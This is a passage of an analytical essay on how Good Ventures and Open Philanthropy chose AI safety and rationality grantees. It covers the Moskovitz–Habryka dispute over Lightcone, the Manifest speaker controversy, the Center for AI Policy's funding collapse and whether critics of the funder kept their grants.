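Habryka was skeptical that other donors could use Open Philanthropy's staff to fund what Good Ventures wouldn't. He thought that if a new donor had more than about $200 million, some of the staff should leave and set up a separate organization, since otherwise they would keep worrying about Moskovitz's reputation when they advised the new donor.

Moskovitz replied that he didn't want that kind of influence. He thought his apparent power over Open Philanthropy came from its lack of other donors, and said he would be happy to leave its board. But he wanted control over grants made with his own money. He complained that everyone else had framed the debate around reputation, when he cared about "where I believe my responsibility lies". He was tired of waking up to find that he had paid to give a platform to "somebody I personally loathe".

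He didn't say who this was. The complaint implies that it had already happened, probably more than once and has little to do with whether anyone had criticized Good Ventures.

Habryka answered that people are also responsible for what they refuse to fund. He said that a forum or other institution that works properly will nearly always give a platform to people its founders can't stand. He found plenty of people on LessWrong despicable, but he saw his job as letting readers form their own opinions of them. He also thought it reckless to spend millions on expanding AI safety while neglecting the places where people in the field could argue and learn from their mistakes. He compared this to a manager who hires too many people, ignores the company's culture, and is partly to blame when the new hires ruin it.

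Both positions are coherent, and more information wouldn't have settled the matter, because the disagreement was over whether paying for a platform makes a donor partly responsible for the people on it. If it does, Moskovitz had a reason not to fund a forum run on Habryka's principles, even a very useful one. Otherwise, he was giving up a lot of good for a clear conscience. Moskovitz wrote that he had long accepted that he wouldn't live up to Habryka's values and was only trying to live up to his own.

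### The chilling effect and the cost of being criticized

Criticism of the funders did come up in the exchange, mostly when Moskovitz explained why he was saying so little about his decisions.

The commenter Ozzie Gooen told Moskovitz that his answers about particular decisions were more useful than his general essays. Moskovitz replied that he was withholding details "for the same reason I want to invest in fewer focus areas", explaining that extra information gave people more to attack. He described the attitude in effective altruism as "give an inch, fight a mile" and said he would be harder to read from then on. He later clarified that he meant attacks from effective altruists, who wanted to debate exactly where he was drawing his lines, both in the comments and in private messages.

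Taken literally, Moskovitz's remarks mean that criticism was one reason for the 2024 exits. Every area Good Ventures funded came with people who might dispute its choices, and he wanted fewer such disputes. But he was talking about effective altruists in general and didn't mention Lightcone. The arguments he described were also quite different from Habryka's 2023 complaints about AI companies and the growth of the field.

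Still, by June 2024 Habryka had a reputation as a critic of Moskovitz. One commenter said they had never seen anyone but Habryka express frustration with Moskovitz, and that Habryka seemed frustrated with most funders. Habryka replied with a long list of people whose work he was grateful for, including several he seriously disagreed with. Moskovitz wrote that "Oliver dislikes us especially", then apologized and said he had been joking to break the tension. Habryka said he had laughed. Another reader mentioned a recent LessWrong comment in which Habryka described some of the harm he thought Open Philanthropy was doing. If he wrote it before the announcement, he was criticizing Open Philanthropy more directly before Lightcone lost its funding than his 2023 post suggests.

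In response to the joke, Moskovitz reminded Habryka that Open Philanthropy's staff had varied opinions and that, as far as he knew, nobody had lost a job over the exits. He then made his best-known concession, that his decisions had had "a chilling effect", and said he hadn't intended this and would try to reduce it. He was relying on Habryka's account of how the staff felt, since he didn't work in the office. Habryka thanked him and said he might send examples of chilling effects as he noticed them.

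This was mainly a concession about Open Philanthropy's employees. It doesn't show that Moskovitz punished grantees for criticizing him, or that they feared he would. But grantmakers who are nervous about a donor's reaction may drop a proposal before he sees it, and grantees may then start guessing what the grantmakers will tolerate. Cremer had described something similar in 2021, when senior academics warned her about a funder that, as far as she could tell, had never threatened anyone.

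Moskovitz grew frustrated as people kept describing his position as concern about "PR risk". He wrote that he seemed unable to make himself understood and that speaking up had been a mistake. He then apologized for losing patience and asked people to quote him instead of paraphrasing. Several commenters thanked him for explaining as much as he had. Unfortunately, he ended up more reluctant to talk, though few other donors have answered a former grantee's questions so openly.

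### The dispute over speakers at Lighthaven

In the same month, people were arguing about Manifest, a festival for fans of prediction markets, which let people bet on future events. Its organizers had rented Lighthaven from Lightcone, and some of their guests had written things about race that others considered racist. Most of the public argument came too late to explain Lightcone's loss of funding, though the controversy looks like an obvious cause.

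Berger announced the exits in Good Ventures' forum post of June 14, 2024, and the affected grantees already knew by then. The Guardian published an article about Lightcone and the speakers on June 16. The next day, an attendee using the name Maniano complained about the guests in *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024* (Maniano, 2024). One of the organizers replied on June 18 in *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?* (Austin, 2024). All three appeared after Good Ventures had made its decision, so none of them could have caused it.

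Maniano had mostly enjoyed Manifest and two related events, and described the people there as friendly and very smart. But Maniano also counted eight special guests at Manifest and LessOnline, one of the related events, who were associated with eugenics or with claims about genetic differences between races. Maniano thought these guests had attracted a noticeable number of attendees who mainly wanted to talk about those subjects, and that effective altruism should distance itself more from the rationality community. Maniano used a pseudonym in case Lightcone or Manifest's organizers took offense, so Moskovitz wasn't the only one people worried about offending.

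Austin replied that he had personally invited about forty of the sixty or so special guests, and told anyone who was angry to blame him, not Lighthaven. He had looked for well-known people with something interesting to say, and didn't endorse all their opinions. The most disputed guest was the writer Richard Hanania, who had publicly advocated prediction markets. Austin found some of Hanania's posts distasteful but thought there was more to him than provocation. A couple of months before the festival, he and the other organizers had worried that they were inviting too many controversial people, so he looked for some especially kind and gracious guests to balance them. One of these was Joe Carlsmith, of Open Philanthropy. Another of the funder's researchers, Ajeya Cotra, was also on the list of speakers, so evidently not all of them thought the event was something to avoid.

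Some people disagreed that balance was the answer. A forecaster who runs an AI think tank said he would normally love an event like Manifest but stayed away because of guests like Hanania. Another commenter defended Hanania's invitation, arguing that he often challenged his right-leaning readers on issues like animal suffering and surrogacy.

A member of the Lighthaven team commented on Maniano's post that Manifest seemed by far the keenest of the venue's customers on provocative speakers, some of whom made the team member cringe. Lightcone had rented Manifest the venue and let it choose the speakers. That is a fair defense of Lightcone's role in Manifest, but it doesn't cover LessOnline, which Lightcone ran itself. Maniano didn't say how many of the eight guests were at each event.

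Moskovitz seems to have had this dispute in mind when he argued with Habryka. One commenter guessed that Moskovitz's remark about extreme opinions referred to Hanania and said it was unfair to blame rationalists, since Manifest was no more a rationalist event than an effective altruist one. Moskovitz replied that rationalists' habit of decoupling made room for such people, even in spaces where rationalists were guests. He cited a forum post from the previous week as a "frankly stark example". He didn't name the post, but Maniano's would fit. He added that he couldn't control which norms effective altruists adopted, only whether he paid for them.

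Hanania had already attended Manifest in 2023, so a similar objection could have influenced Moskovitz before June 2024. Moskovitz also spoke as if he had held this view of the community for some time. The 2024 festival probably confirmed an opinion he had already acted on. It may also be one reason Berger didn't name rationality community building when Good Ventures reopened a few areas in 2025.

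### The podcast and Open Philanthropy's reply

Habryka made his case again on a podcast in April 2025. According to the hosts' summary in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (Van Nostrand and Telleen-Lawton, 2025), he thought Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. He thought this affected grants because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions, so a project that was safe but needed explaining had little chance of being funded.

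This explanation fits what Moskovitz had written about his lack of time, and it doesn't require anyone to have acted in bad faith. If a donor has ten minutes for a grant and the case for it takes an hour to explain, he may reject it even if the full case would have convinced him. A grantee with an odd-looking project would face the same obstacle whether or not it had publicly criticized Open Philanthropy. But the summary is Habryka's view of what was happening inside two organizations he didn't work for.

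The hosts invited Open Philanthropy to send someone to record its own episode. It declined but sent a written reply, which the hosts linked to and read aloud at the end of Habryka's episode. He and the hosts still considered his episode one-sided, and the hosts offered to record another with anyone who wanted to argue against him.

Habryka didn't think Good Ventures' restrictions were the only problem with Open Philanthropy, though his account of the 2024 exits can give that impression. When one listener in the LessWrong discussion of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* took him to be saying that Open Philanthropy would make perfectly good grants if Good Ventures let it, he replied that he didn't believe this. He thought Open Philanthropy's overall effect was bad even apart from the donor's restrictions, though he was much less confident about that, and he guessed that it would probably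 be good for the world if Karnofsky were still in charge.

### How outsiders read the case

Several people thought Habryka had been unfair to Moskovitz. In the discussion under Good Ventures' announcement, one commenter argued that Moskovitz considered himself morally responsible for the consequences of his gifts. The commenter's explanation was that Open Philanthropy had spent his money on things he disapproved of too many times, so he had decided to do fewer things and do them properly. Habryka thought this ignored how often Moskovitz had mentioned the burden of defending his grants. Moskovitz replied that not endorsing some of the grants was part of the reason for his decision, but not all of it.

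Another commenter at first felt that something was going wrong, but came to see the exits as a step toward things working as they should. It seemed healthier to them for projects to depend on people who wholeheartedly believed in them. They wondered why Open Philanthropy couldn't have taken on more of the burden, since it already did most of the work of grantmaking. One guess they offered was that its staff had focused on finding the best individual grants, taken too little responsibility for what the funding as a whole encouraged people to do, and left the donors to deal with the results.

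The argument resumed in the comments on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* in 2025. One commenter pointed out that Moskovitz had repeatedly objected to having his reasons reduced to reputation, and quoted several of those objections. Habryka answered that Moskovitz had corrected some misreadings but confirmed the broad outline, and seemed uncomfortable with what his own statements implied. The commenter agreed that reputation was a factor, but thought that treating it as the whole explanation left out a lot and mostly made Moskovitz look worse. That seems right, because Moskovitz volunteered too many other reasons, some unflattering to himself, for reputation to have been the only one.

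Others focused more on Lightcone's conduct. One reader of the podcast transcript called it "a self-indulgent whinge" and said that it might be enough to explain why the funders had lost interest. None of these readers came closer to saying that Habryka's way of criticizing people had lost him the funding. The comment is weak evidence about 2024, since the podcast came ten months later, but Moskovitz may well have reacted similarly to earlier remarks.

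Telleen-Lawton also posted the episode on the EA Forum as *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*. Yarrow Bouchard gave a harsher reading there in May 2025. Bouchard thought Moskovitz had cut ties because he objected morally to what Bouchard regarded as racism in the rationality community, including in Habryka's own views. Bouchard argued that Habryka avoided discussing this moral disagreement by describing the dispute as one of truth against reputation. Bouchard admitted to knowing very little of the background and possibly misunderstanding both men. Moskovitz didn't mention racism in his exchange with Habryka, but his complaint about paying for platforms for people he loathed is compatible with this reading.

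### How much the criticism mattered

By Moskovitz's own account, Lightcone would have lost its funding even if Habryka and Pace had never published their 2023 messages and Habryka had kept his opinion of the funders to himself. As long as Lightcone ran the same website and the same venue, with the same guests, Moskovitz would still have been associated with a community he didn't want to be responsible for. He would also still have lacked the time to evaluate Lightcone himself, and he still wouldn't have trusted Open Philanthropy to do it for him.

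The best-supported explanation is that Moskovitz didn't want to be associated with the people doing the work. He could have given the more flattering explanation that the work had turned out to be weak, but he said he thought it was probably good. His lack of trust in the grantmakers explains why he excluded the whole community instead of letting the grantmakers choose which parts to keep. His account could be incomplete, since few donors would admit to dropping a charity because its director had been rude to them.

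Subject matter explains much less here than it did for the animal charities. Good Ventures was still funding AI safety work, including efforts to bring new people into the field, and Moskovitz wanted to give AI safety more of his attention. Lightcone lost its funding because it belonged to the rationality community and helped that community grow. The label "rationality community building" mostly describes whom the money would help, rather than a subject.

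Criticism probably contributed to the decision, though mostly criticism in general rather than anything specific Habryka said. Moskovitz was tired of defending his choices to effective altruists and gave this as a reason for funding fewer areas. He also knew that Habryka disliked what he was doing, which very likely affected how he felt about paying for LessWrong. But nobody has produced a statement from Moskovitz, Good Ventures or Open Philanthropy that connects a particular criticism by Habryka to the decision, and Habryka's own explanation doesn't depend on such a connection.

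The two causes are hard to separate any further because the rationality community argues with funders in public. Some of what Moskovitz disliked about the community may have been the way it criticized people, including him. His gift to MIRI two years later suggests that neither cause automatically ruled out funding by then.

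## The Center for AI Policy: criticism that followed a refusal of funding

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a small group in Washington that lobbied Congress for strict AI safety laws. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy and several other funders refused to fund it. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, then published a long criticism of how AI safety funders chose their grants. Green-Lowe is a critic of Open Philanthropy who doesn't have its funding, but it refused that funding before he published his criticism.

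### How CAIP ran out of money

CAIP began in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. Green-Lowe, a former product safety litigator, joined to write legislation and later became director. By January 2025 he had ten staff, including lobbyists with long experience on Capitol Hill. CAIP's main proposal was a model bill that would require private audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a new government office block a system's release if its audit wasn't good enough.

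By May 2025, Green-Lowe could cite 406 meetings with congressional offices and 46 appearances in the mainstream press. Three offices had accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills, but none of those bills passed, which he blamed on an unusually unproductive Congress. He may well have been right, but funders still had very few results to show for all that activity.

CAIP was a 501(c)(4), a type of American nonprofit that can lobby much more freely than an ordinary charity. Donors can't deduct gifts to these groups, and many foundations can't give to them at all. Even so, CAIP raised money easily in 2024, when several donors wrote six-figure checks after half-hour video calls. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported CAIP more than once. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker, turned it down with a form letter in March 2024.

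In 2025 CAIP's funding fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and Macroscopic Ventures all declined to fund it. MIRI also declined, although it was at odds with Open Philanthropy and, like CAIP, wanted governments to restrain AI companies, so the reasons for turning CAIP down were not unique to Open Philanthropy.

When Green-Lowe appealed to the public for donations in May, CAIP had about $150,000 left and needed at least $133,000 a month. CAIP also sought $400,000 for a project on chemical and biological risks from AI. One reader of the appeal gave $10,000. In June, Green-Lowe announced that CAIP could no longer pay any of its staff and had stopped operating.

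### What Open Philanthropy said

Open Philanthropy never funded CAIP. According to Green-Lowe, Open Philanthropy decided against funding it shortly before April 2025, after CAIP had sent information for several months. CAIP's application must therefore have been under way by early 2025 at the latest, before he published any of the series.

He later published the refusal email in full. In it, Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's thinking on policy and said its lobbying record was better than staff had first thought. But it set an especially high bar for 501(c)(4) groups, because few donors could support them and several other such groups were now doing great work. It thought CAIP was good at developing and explaining policy ideas, which an ordinary charity could do. It still doubted CAIP's political skills.

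Green-Lowe complained that the email contained no scores or benchmarks, so he couldn't tell how many meetings or edited bills Open Philanthropy would have expected for the roughly $2 million CAIP had cost. The complaint is fair, but the email was much more candid than the others he received. Longview said CAIP was doing good work but other opportunities were more promising, and Macroscopic gave no reason.

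Open Philanthropy had also recommended $3 million in August 2024 for Americans for Responsible Innovation, another 501(c)(4) that lobbies on AI. It was evidently willing to fund lobbying, so its stated doubts about CAIP in particular are more believable. It may also have preferred a group with more modest aims, since Green-Lowe himself described Americans for Responsible Innovation as better placed to promote moderate bills. One donor told him it looked at how much good a law would do and how close it had come to passing. He thought CAIP should have scored well on that test because its bill, though less likely to pass, would do far more good if it did.

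### The argument for more lobbying

Green-Lowe's series, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, consisted of seven posts published in May and June 2025. The first combined the appeal for donations with a longer account of what CAIP had been doing and why. He then argued that good policy ideas don't spread or become law by themselves, and that the field had already done most of the basic research it needed but had left a long list of useful proposals with no one to promote them. The last two posts tried to explain why funders had let this happen.

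He supported the argument with a headcount of people working on American AI policy outside government. Going by job titles on websites and LinkedIn, he found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He thought the ratio should be reversed. In his view, research helped only by making advocates more effective. He compared it to surveying, which is very useful to a crew of a thousand builders, but if there are only two people to build the houses, neither should spend the year on it.

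Green-Lowe allowed for researchers doing some advocacy too by supposing that 200 of them spent a tenth of their time on it, at half the effectiveness of a professional. That still left about 180 researchers to 65 advocates. A bigger problem is that some research may be useful without any lobbyist, for instance if an AI company adopts a safety practice because a paper recommended it. The headcount also included people regardless of who paid them, so it doesn't measure what Open Philanthropy chose to fund.

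### The census of grantmakers

For the sixth post, Green-Lowe looked up everyone who seemed to evaluate AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund to see how many had worked in politics. He counted someone as a full expert if they had spent several years in politics or government, including at least one job persuading others to take a political position. He counted borderline cases as half an expert and people with about a year of experience, such as a few internships, as 15% of one.

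He found one definite expert, five borderline cases and ten people with a little experience, which together he counted as the equivalent of five experts. By a similar method he counted 19 academic-style researchers, almost four for every political expert. He suspected that the funders preferred research because it was what they knew. The post combines the totals for the five funders and gives no separate ratio for Open Philanthropy. It credits Open Philanthropy with hiring a governance expert in April 2025, who is probably the one definite expert in the count.

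The ratio depends heavily on how the five borderline people are classified. Counting them entirely as political experts gives 2.2 researchers per expert, while counting them entirely as researchers gives 8.6. Green-Lowe also grouped recent graduates with the researchers, and he could not include the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous evaluators. He rated that fund, the one that had supported CAIP, above average for political expertise, so this part of the evidence fits his theory.

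In the seventh post, Green-Lowe made a stronger claim, that nobody working on AI safety grants at these funders had ever been a grantmaker at a traditional foundation. The closest he found were a former head of fundraising, three people who had spent a few years at mainstream nonprofits, and two who had held brief, unrelated jobs at charities. Later in the post, he mentioned a Longview grantmaker who had run nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation for a decade. Green-Lowe hadn't counted him because he didn't work on AI, but Longview's AI team could have asked him for advice.

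Green-Lowe thought traditional grantmakers would have brought written scoring systems. He had helped run competitions for homelessness funding in about 30 counties, where a program might earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised. Judges averaged their scores and published the results. He wanted AI safety funders to do something similar, but would have let them overrule a score if they explained why in writing.

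Open Philanthropy published criteria for AI governance applicants, including their track record and the cost-effectiveness of their plans, but it weighed these as a whole instead of scoring each one. One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that targets would encourage groups to schedule hundreds of useless meetings. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund once suggested comparing grants by "micro-dooms" (one-in-a-million reductions in the chance of catastrophe), but later decided that such estimates were too hard to get right.

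Green-Lowe's own argument partly supports the grantmakers. He wrote that AI governance provides almost no feedback, because the catastrophe either happens or it doesn't. By contrast, a homelessness program can count apartments within a year, and everyone agrees that apartments are the goal. Points for meetings with congressional staff would only be as good as the guess about what those meetings achieve. Writing the guess down would at least let applicants argue with it, which is probably the best reason to write it down.

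### Replies, and doubts about CAIP

Green-Lowe sent the last two posts to all five funders a week before publishing them. Several funders corrected factual errors, and one grantmaker warned that public complaints like his would make it harder to recruit people with political experience. Green-Lowe said none of the responses addressed his main criticisms.

Habryka apparently wrote one of the firmest defenses of Open Philanthropy. His defense carries some weight because he had reason to welcome an attack on the organization, having told Moskovitz a year earlier that its grantmaking was bad for the world. He argued that its staff already talked constantly to people with policy experience. The relevant teams had only about ten people, and each hire had to meet so many other requirements that also requiring a political career was unrealistic. Green-Lowe answered that most of the outside contacts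 Habryka had in mind were think tank researchers, who know about policy but haven't run campaigns or lobbied anyone.

Other readers focused on what was wrong with CAIP. One argued that when every major funder has passed on a well-known group, there is usually a reason, and that funders have strong incentives not to publish it. Green-Lowe replied that he would probably have accepted the funders' judgment if one of them had told him whom CAIP had offended or why its proposals were unrealistic. Nobody had told him, which was partly why he was on the forum.

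Another reader guessed that donors had lost confidence when Thomas Larsen, a co-founder with good connections in AI safety, left in the spring of 2024. Green-Lowe at first called this a possible factor. He said Larsen had found political change harder than expected and doubted that CAIP could achieve enough in the time left before superintelligence. Although Green-Lowe was blaming the funders' procedures, he later agreed with a commenter that Larsen's departure, and the weight funders gave it, was the most important part of the story. He thought the funders had overreacted to it.

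A former CAIP employee, who also wanted more money for advocacy, acknowledged that CAIP had hired too quickly, put people in unsuitable jobs and had internal disagreements about its direction. Several people who knew the funding world had told the employee that these problems mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy, and the employee came to give the problems more weight. Nobody consulted thought CAIP had done more harm than good, but the employee said nobody really knew whether it had made a difference.

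Funders' caution about policy work probably made these doubts more damaging. *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* describes funders who tried to limit the risks by looking for very senior people they knew well, with perhaps 20 years of experience. CAIP, founded by four newcomers to politics, was a poor match for those criteria. In a comment on Green-Lowe's appeal, a reader who worked in government relations suggested that press coverage linking AI safety lobbyists to their wealthy donors might also have scared funders off. Another commenter thought that funders who had invested in AI companies, or whose friends had, would be reluctant to pay for restraints on those companies, but admitted that Tallinn had funded CAIP despite being an early investor in Anthropic.

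### Whether funders moved toward advocacy

Open Philanthropy hired its governance expert before Green-Lowe's series began, so the series can't have prompted that hire. Longview advertised for an AI policy specialist in June 2025, while Green-Lowe was publishing the series.

The grants themselves show little sign of a large move toward lobbying. *Stop donating to AI safety research*, which makes much the same case as Green-Lowe, found only three policy grants among 158 that one Coefficient Giving fund made in 2025. A reader named several more, including grants to the Center for a New American Security and GovAI, and the author conceded that searching for the word "policy" was a crude method. But the author believed that all the additional groups were ordinary charities, which face tighter limits on lobbying. The former CAIP employee estimated very roughly that direct advocacy received 2.5%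 of all AI safety money, or about $20 million a year.

Moskovitz's 2026 gift to MIRI suggests that he had some interest in advocacy, but it offers little evidence about whether the grantmakers had changed their minds about groups like CAIP.

### Counting critics who have no funding

Open Philanthropy has said that it turns down the vast majority of the opportunities it comes across. Most people with an opinion of it, favorable or not, will therefore have no funding from it, and some will form or publish their opinion because it refused them.

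Suppose 100 groups apply to a funder that ignores criticism when choosing grantees. It funds 20 and refuses 80. Half of each set, 10 funded groups and 40 refused ones, privately think the funder's strategy is mistaken. The refused doubters have little to lose, so 20 of them say so publicly, but only one of the funded doubters does. The public sees 21 critics, 20 of them without funding, which makes it look as if the funder punishes criticism.

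Someone who notices only the one funded critic could make the opposite mistake of concluding that nearly all grantees are content when half of them have doubts. Those with doubts may be keeping quiet out of fear, because they like the staff, or because they would rather focus on their work. Apart Research, an AI safety group that had hoped for more support from Open Philanthropy, wrote that it had been "somewhat unlucky" with the depth of the funder's reviews. Green-Lowe took this as a very polite way of saying that Apart had no idea why it wasn't getting more money. He was freer to call the same lack of explanation outrageous, though he still had something to lose, since he said he would return to the field if somebody funded him.

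The order of events is easy to establish for CAIP because Green-Lowe published the refusal and said when it happened. It can be much harder to establish for a former grantee. Suppose a group learns privately in March that its funder won't renew its grant, criticizes the funder in April, and receives its last payment in December. Anyone relying on the published essay and the grants database would see criticism followed by a loss of funding, even though the decision came first. Wild Animal Initiative knew roughly two years in advance that its money would end, so the gap between the decision and the last payment can easily be long enough to cause this mistake.

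## Critics who kept their funding, and a test of who could still be funded

Open Philanthropy had already refused to fund Green-Lowe when he criticized it, so he had less to lose than a current grantee would. On November 14, 2024, Luke Muehlhauser, who posts on the EA Forum as lukeprog, tried to correct some misconceptions about Open Philanthropy's grantmaking. He wrote that it was "fine and normal" for grantees to disagree with the organization, even substantially, and that it had funded "hundreds of people who disagree with us" about fundamental premises of its work on catastrophic risks, including some who doubted that AI posed such a risk.

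Habryka replied about eight hours later. In a footnote, he agreed that Open Philanthropy seemed happy to work with people who were highly critical of it, but his best guess was that this was much less true of Good Ventures. He thought that publicly criticizing Good Ventures or Moskovitz could greatly affect whether Open Philanthropy managed to get a grant paid, and that criticizing Open Philanthropy would also hurt a grantee's chances with Good Ventures, but much less.

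Habryka gave no example of this happening to anyone. Muehlhauser answered several of Habryka's other points on November 19 but not this one. That may mean nothing, since he had warned that he wouldn't have much time for comments.

Muehlhauser's original post left out at least one of the donor's restrictions. He wrote that his team regularly recommended right-of-center AI policy work to "several funders", and a reader called Jason noticed that he hadn't named Good Ventures. Muehlhauser then confirmed that Good Ventures didn't think it was the right funder for some of that work. His remarks about disagreement don't mention Good Ventures either, so they are best read as describing the staff's attitude, not the donors'.

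A critic Good Ventures wouldn't fund might still find another donor through Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser said it regularly advised more than 20 other philanthropists on catastrophic risks. In the past year it had helped move tens of millions of dollars of their money, some of it to organizations that Good Ventures had just dropped. But he said these donors declined most of its recommendations.

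Habryka thought Good Ventures still supplied at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, particularly for his own team. Habryka offered to bet that the share was above 90% for 2024, excluding gifts that other donors would have made anyway, though he accepted it might be much lower in AI policy. In 2025 roughly a fifth of the money came from other donors, so 95% is probably too high now, at least if the gifts Habryka excluded are counted. But a grantee who offended Moskovitz would still have been cut off from most of the money.

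### Prizes for disagreeing

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy launched the AI Worldviews Contest, which offered prizes for essays that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) named six winners from 135 entries that September.

The two first prizes were worth $50,000 each. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow shared one for arguing that interest rates suggested investors did not expect AI to make them very rich or kill them within thirty years. People who expect either outcome have less reason to save, so rates should be high if investors expect one, and rates were not high. Quintin Pope won the other for arguing that human evolution is no evidence for a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in an AI's abilities after which it no longer behaves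 well. Soares, of MIRI, had popularized that worry.

The other prizes were $37,500 or $25,000. David Wheaton estimated a default chance below 1% of "deceptive alignment", in which an AI only pretends to share its trainers' goals. Michael Cohen argued that training an AI to imitate people is probably safe. Alex Bates wrote about how uncertainty in the inputs affects forecasts of AI risk, and Zach Freitas-Groff estimated the risk by comparing AI with broader classes of events.

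Judging by their titles alone, most of the winners fit Yudkowsky's complaint that all the money went to arguments for later timelines or lower risk. An Open Philanthropy staff member told a reader that the judges had looked for the best challenges to the organization's views, so it wasn't surprising that the winners disagreed with them. Open Philanthropy was already worried about AI, so a case for worrying less was an obvious challenge, but a case that it wasn't nearly worried enough would have been one too. Schukraft wrote that another panel of judges could reasonably have picked different winners, and six prizes are too few to establish a bias.

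The contest does show that the donors would pay for some kinds of disagreement. Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) lists the full $225,000 among its own grants. The essays also threatened the program, because if AI isn't very dangerous, much of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety has been a waste. But Open Philanthropy had asked for them, and it had asked for arguments about AI, not about its staff or Moskovitz, so it could reward the essays and still resent a grantee who criticized it in public.

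### Grantees who disagreed about AI

At the same time, Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute. From June to October 2022, the institute had run a tournament in which skilled forecasters and subject specialists estimated the chances of various catastrophes and tried to persuade each other. The forecasters ended up much less worried about AI than the specialists. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI.

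Open Philanthropy hadn't paid for the tournament. In December 2022, after it ended but before the institute published its write-up, Open Philanthropy staff recommended two grants to the institute totaling $6.3 million over three years. The institute went on to receive more money than before, even though the write-up was a prominent challenge to its funder's views. A June 2025 list of grants from Open Philanthropy includes another $10.08 million in general support.

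Epoch AI, which studies trends in machine learning and what they imply about future AI, has also kept its funding. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* lists a first general grant of $1.96 million. Open Philanthropy later recommended $188,558 for Epoch's "worldview investigations" related to AI and $6.9 million in general support in April 2023. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* lists another $4.1 million over two years, awarded in February 2025. The four grants total about $13.2 million.

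Some of Epoch's staff have publicly doubted common views of AI risk. Epoch is therefore an example of a funded group with unusual opinions about AI, but not of a grantee that criticized Open Philanthropy and kept its funding.

Muehlhauser's post helps explain why Open Philanthropy would tolerate this sort of disagreement. He wrote that Open Philanthropy was very uncertain about how large the risk from AI was, which risks mattered most and what would reduce them. It therefore spent most of its AI money on training people and on basic research, such as Epoch's. Punishing researchers for unexpected findings would defeat the purpose of funding them.

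He also wanted grantees to criticize AI companies. He said this happened too rarely, but that several of them did it regularly. When some readers doubted this, he posted a list of examples a colleague had collected. Habryka questioned whether Open Philanthropy had ever funded one of the journalists on it. The colleague checked again and found the list wrongly included two journalists from a publication Open Philanthropy had never funded. Habryka and Muehlhauser didn't disagree much about criticism of the companies. Habryka had already written that Open Philanthropy no longer much minded criticism of OpenAI. He thought criticizing Anthropic was slightly risky, particularly for someone who called the company harmful or told it to stop, but that a mixture of praise and criticism was fine.

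Critics of the funder itself who kept its support are much harder to find. MIRI received a larger grant after it disputed the 2016 review, and Lightcone kept its funding for LessWrong after Habryka and Pace published their messages in 2023. Both happened before the 2024 exits, while Moskovitz still mostly deferred to the grantmakers, so they are weak evidence of what he would tolerate once he stopped deferring.

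### Habryka's list

Between the exits and Muehlhauser's statement that November, Habryka published a list of organizations and people he thought could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy. He doubted that it still wanted to fund any organization he had been excited about.

His list included:

- MIRI, Lightcone and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI);
- the Long-Term Future Fund;
- the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, and several programs for talented students;
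- Epistea, which runs AI safety and rationality projects in Prague;
- the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group founded by Paul Christiano;
- Redwood Research, which he called a guess and was quite uncertain about.

He also named many of the people he credited with creating the field, including Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Kokotajlo and Carlsmith. Carlsmith was an odd choice, since he worked at Open Philanthropy.

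Habryka thought that anyone who wanted a grant for work on the long-term future now had to seem safe for Open Philanthropy's reputation. They couldn't say weird or controversial things, associate with anything Moskovitz disliked, or look likely to turn against Open Philanthropy politically. By his account, nobody would tell grantees about these conditions, and those who didn't take the hint would receive less and less funding. He described this as speculation about people who had reason to hide what they were doing, but he was quite confident of the general trend.

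If he was right, a grantee could lose funding for its criticism and outsiders would have no evidence to check, so the theory is hard to prove or refute. The names are more useful because some of those organizations have since applied for money or received it.

One commenter objected at the time that Open Philanthropy had been FHI's biggest funder, with a grant of £13.3 million in 2018. Habryka replied that he meant what Open Philanthropy would do now, and the commenter agreed that it would probably turn FHI down if FHI still existed. Another commenter said that many of the field's early researchers, himself included, had jobs at AI companies or in government and didn't need a grant. That doesn't show that Open Philanthropy would have funded them, though it is a good reason not to feel sorry for them.

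A third commenter attributed the list to how few technical AI safety grants Open Philanthropy made. It had only two people making these grants, and apart from some academics they seemed to fund only a handful of groups, so most organizations would miss out whether or not anyone disliked them. Habryka agreed that people often overlooked how limited this grantmaking had been, but pointed out that Open Philanthropy also funded a great deal of policy work and training.

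Habryka had also specified that by "unable to get funding" he meant unable to get it for the work that the people themselves considered most important. The distinction is sensible, because a researcher who has to drop a favorite project to win a grant has lost something. But it means that a new grant to someone on the list isn't enough to show whether Habryka was wrong about them.

### What has happened to the names on the list

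A grant to Redwood is the clearest evidence against one of Habryka's guesses. Good Ventures lists $1.1 million for Redwood to work with outside researchers on technical projects, under Open Philanthropy's 2025 request for proposals, so Redwood could get money from both the grantmakers and the donor. The grant was far smaller than the $10.7 million over 18 months that Open Philanthropy had recommended in 2022, and it was for particular collaborations, whereas Redwood could choose how to spend the earlier grant. Habryka was wrong if he meant that Redwood couldn't be funded at all, but he might still have been right that it couldn't get general support.

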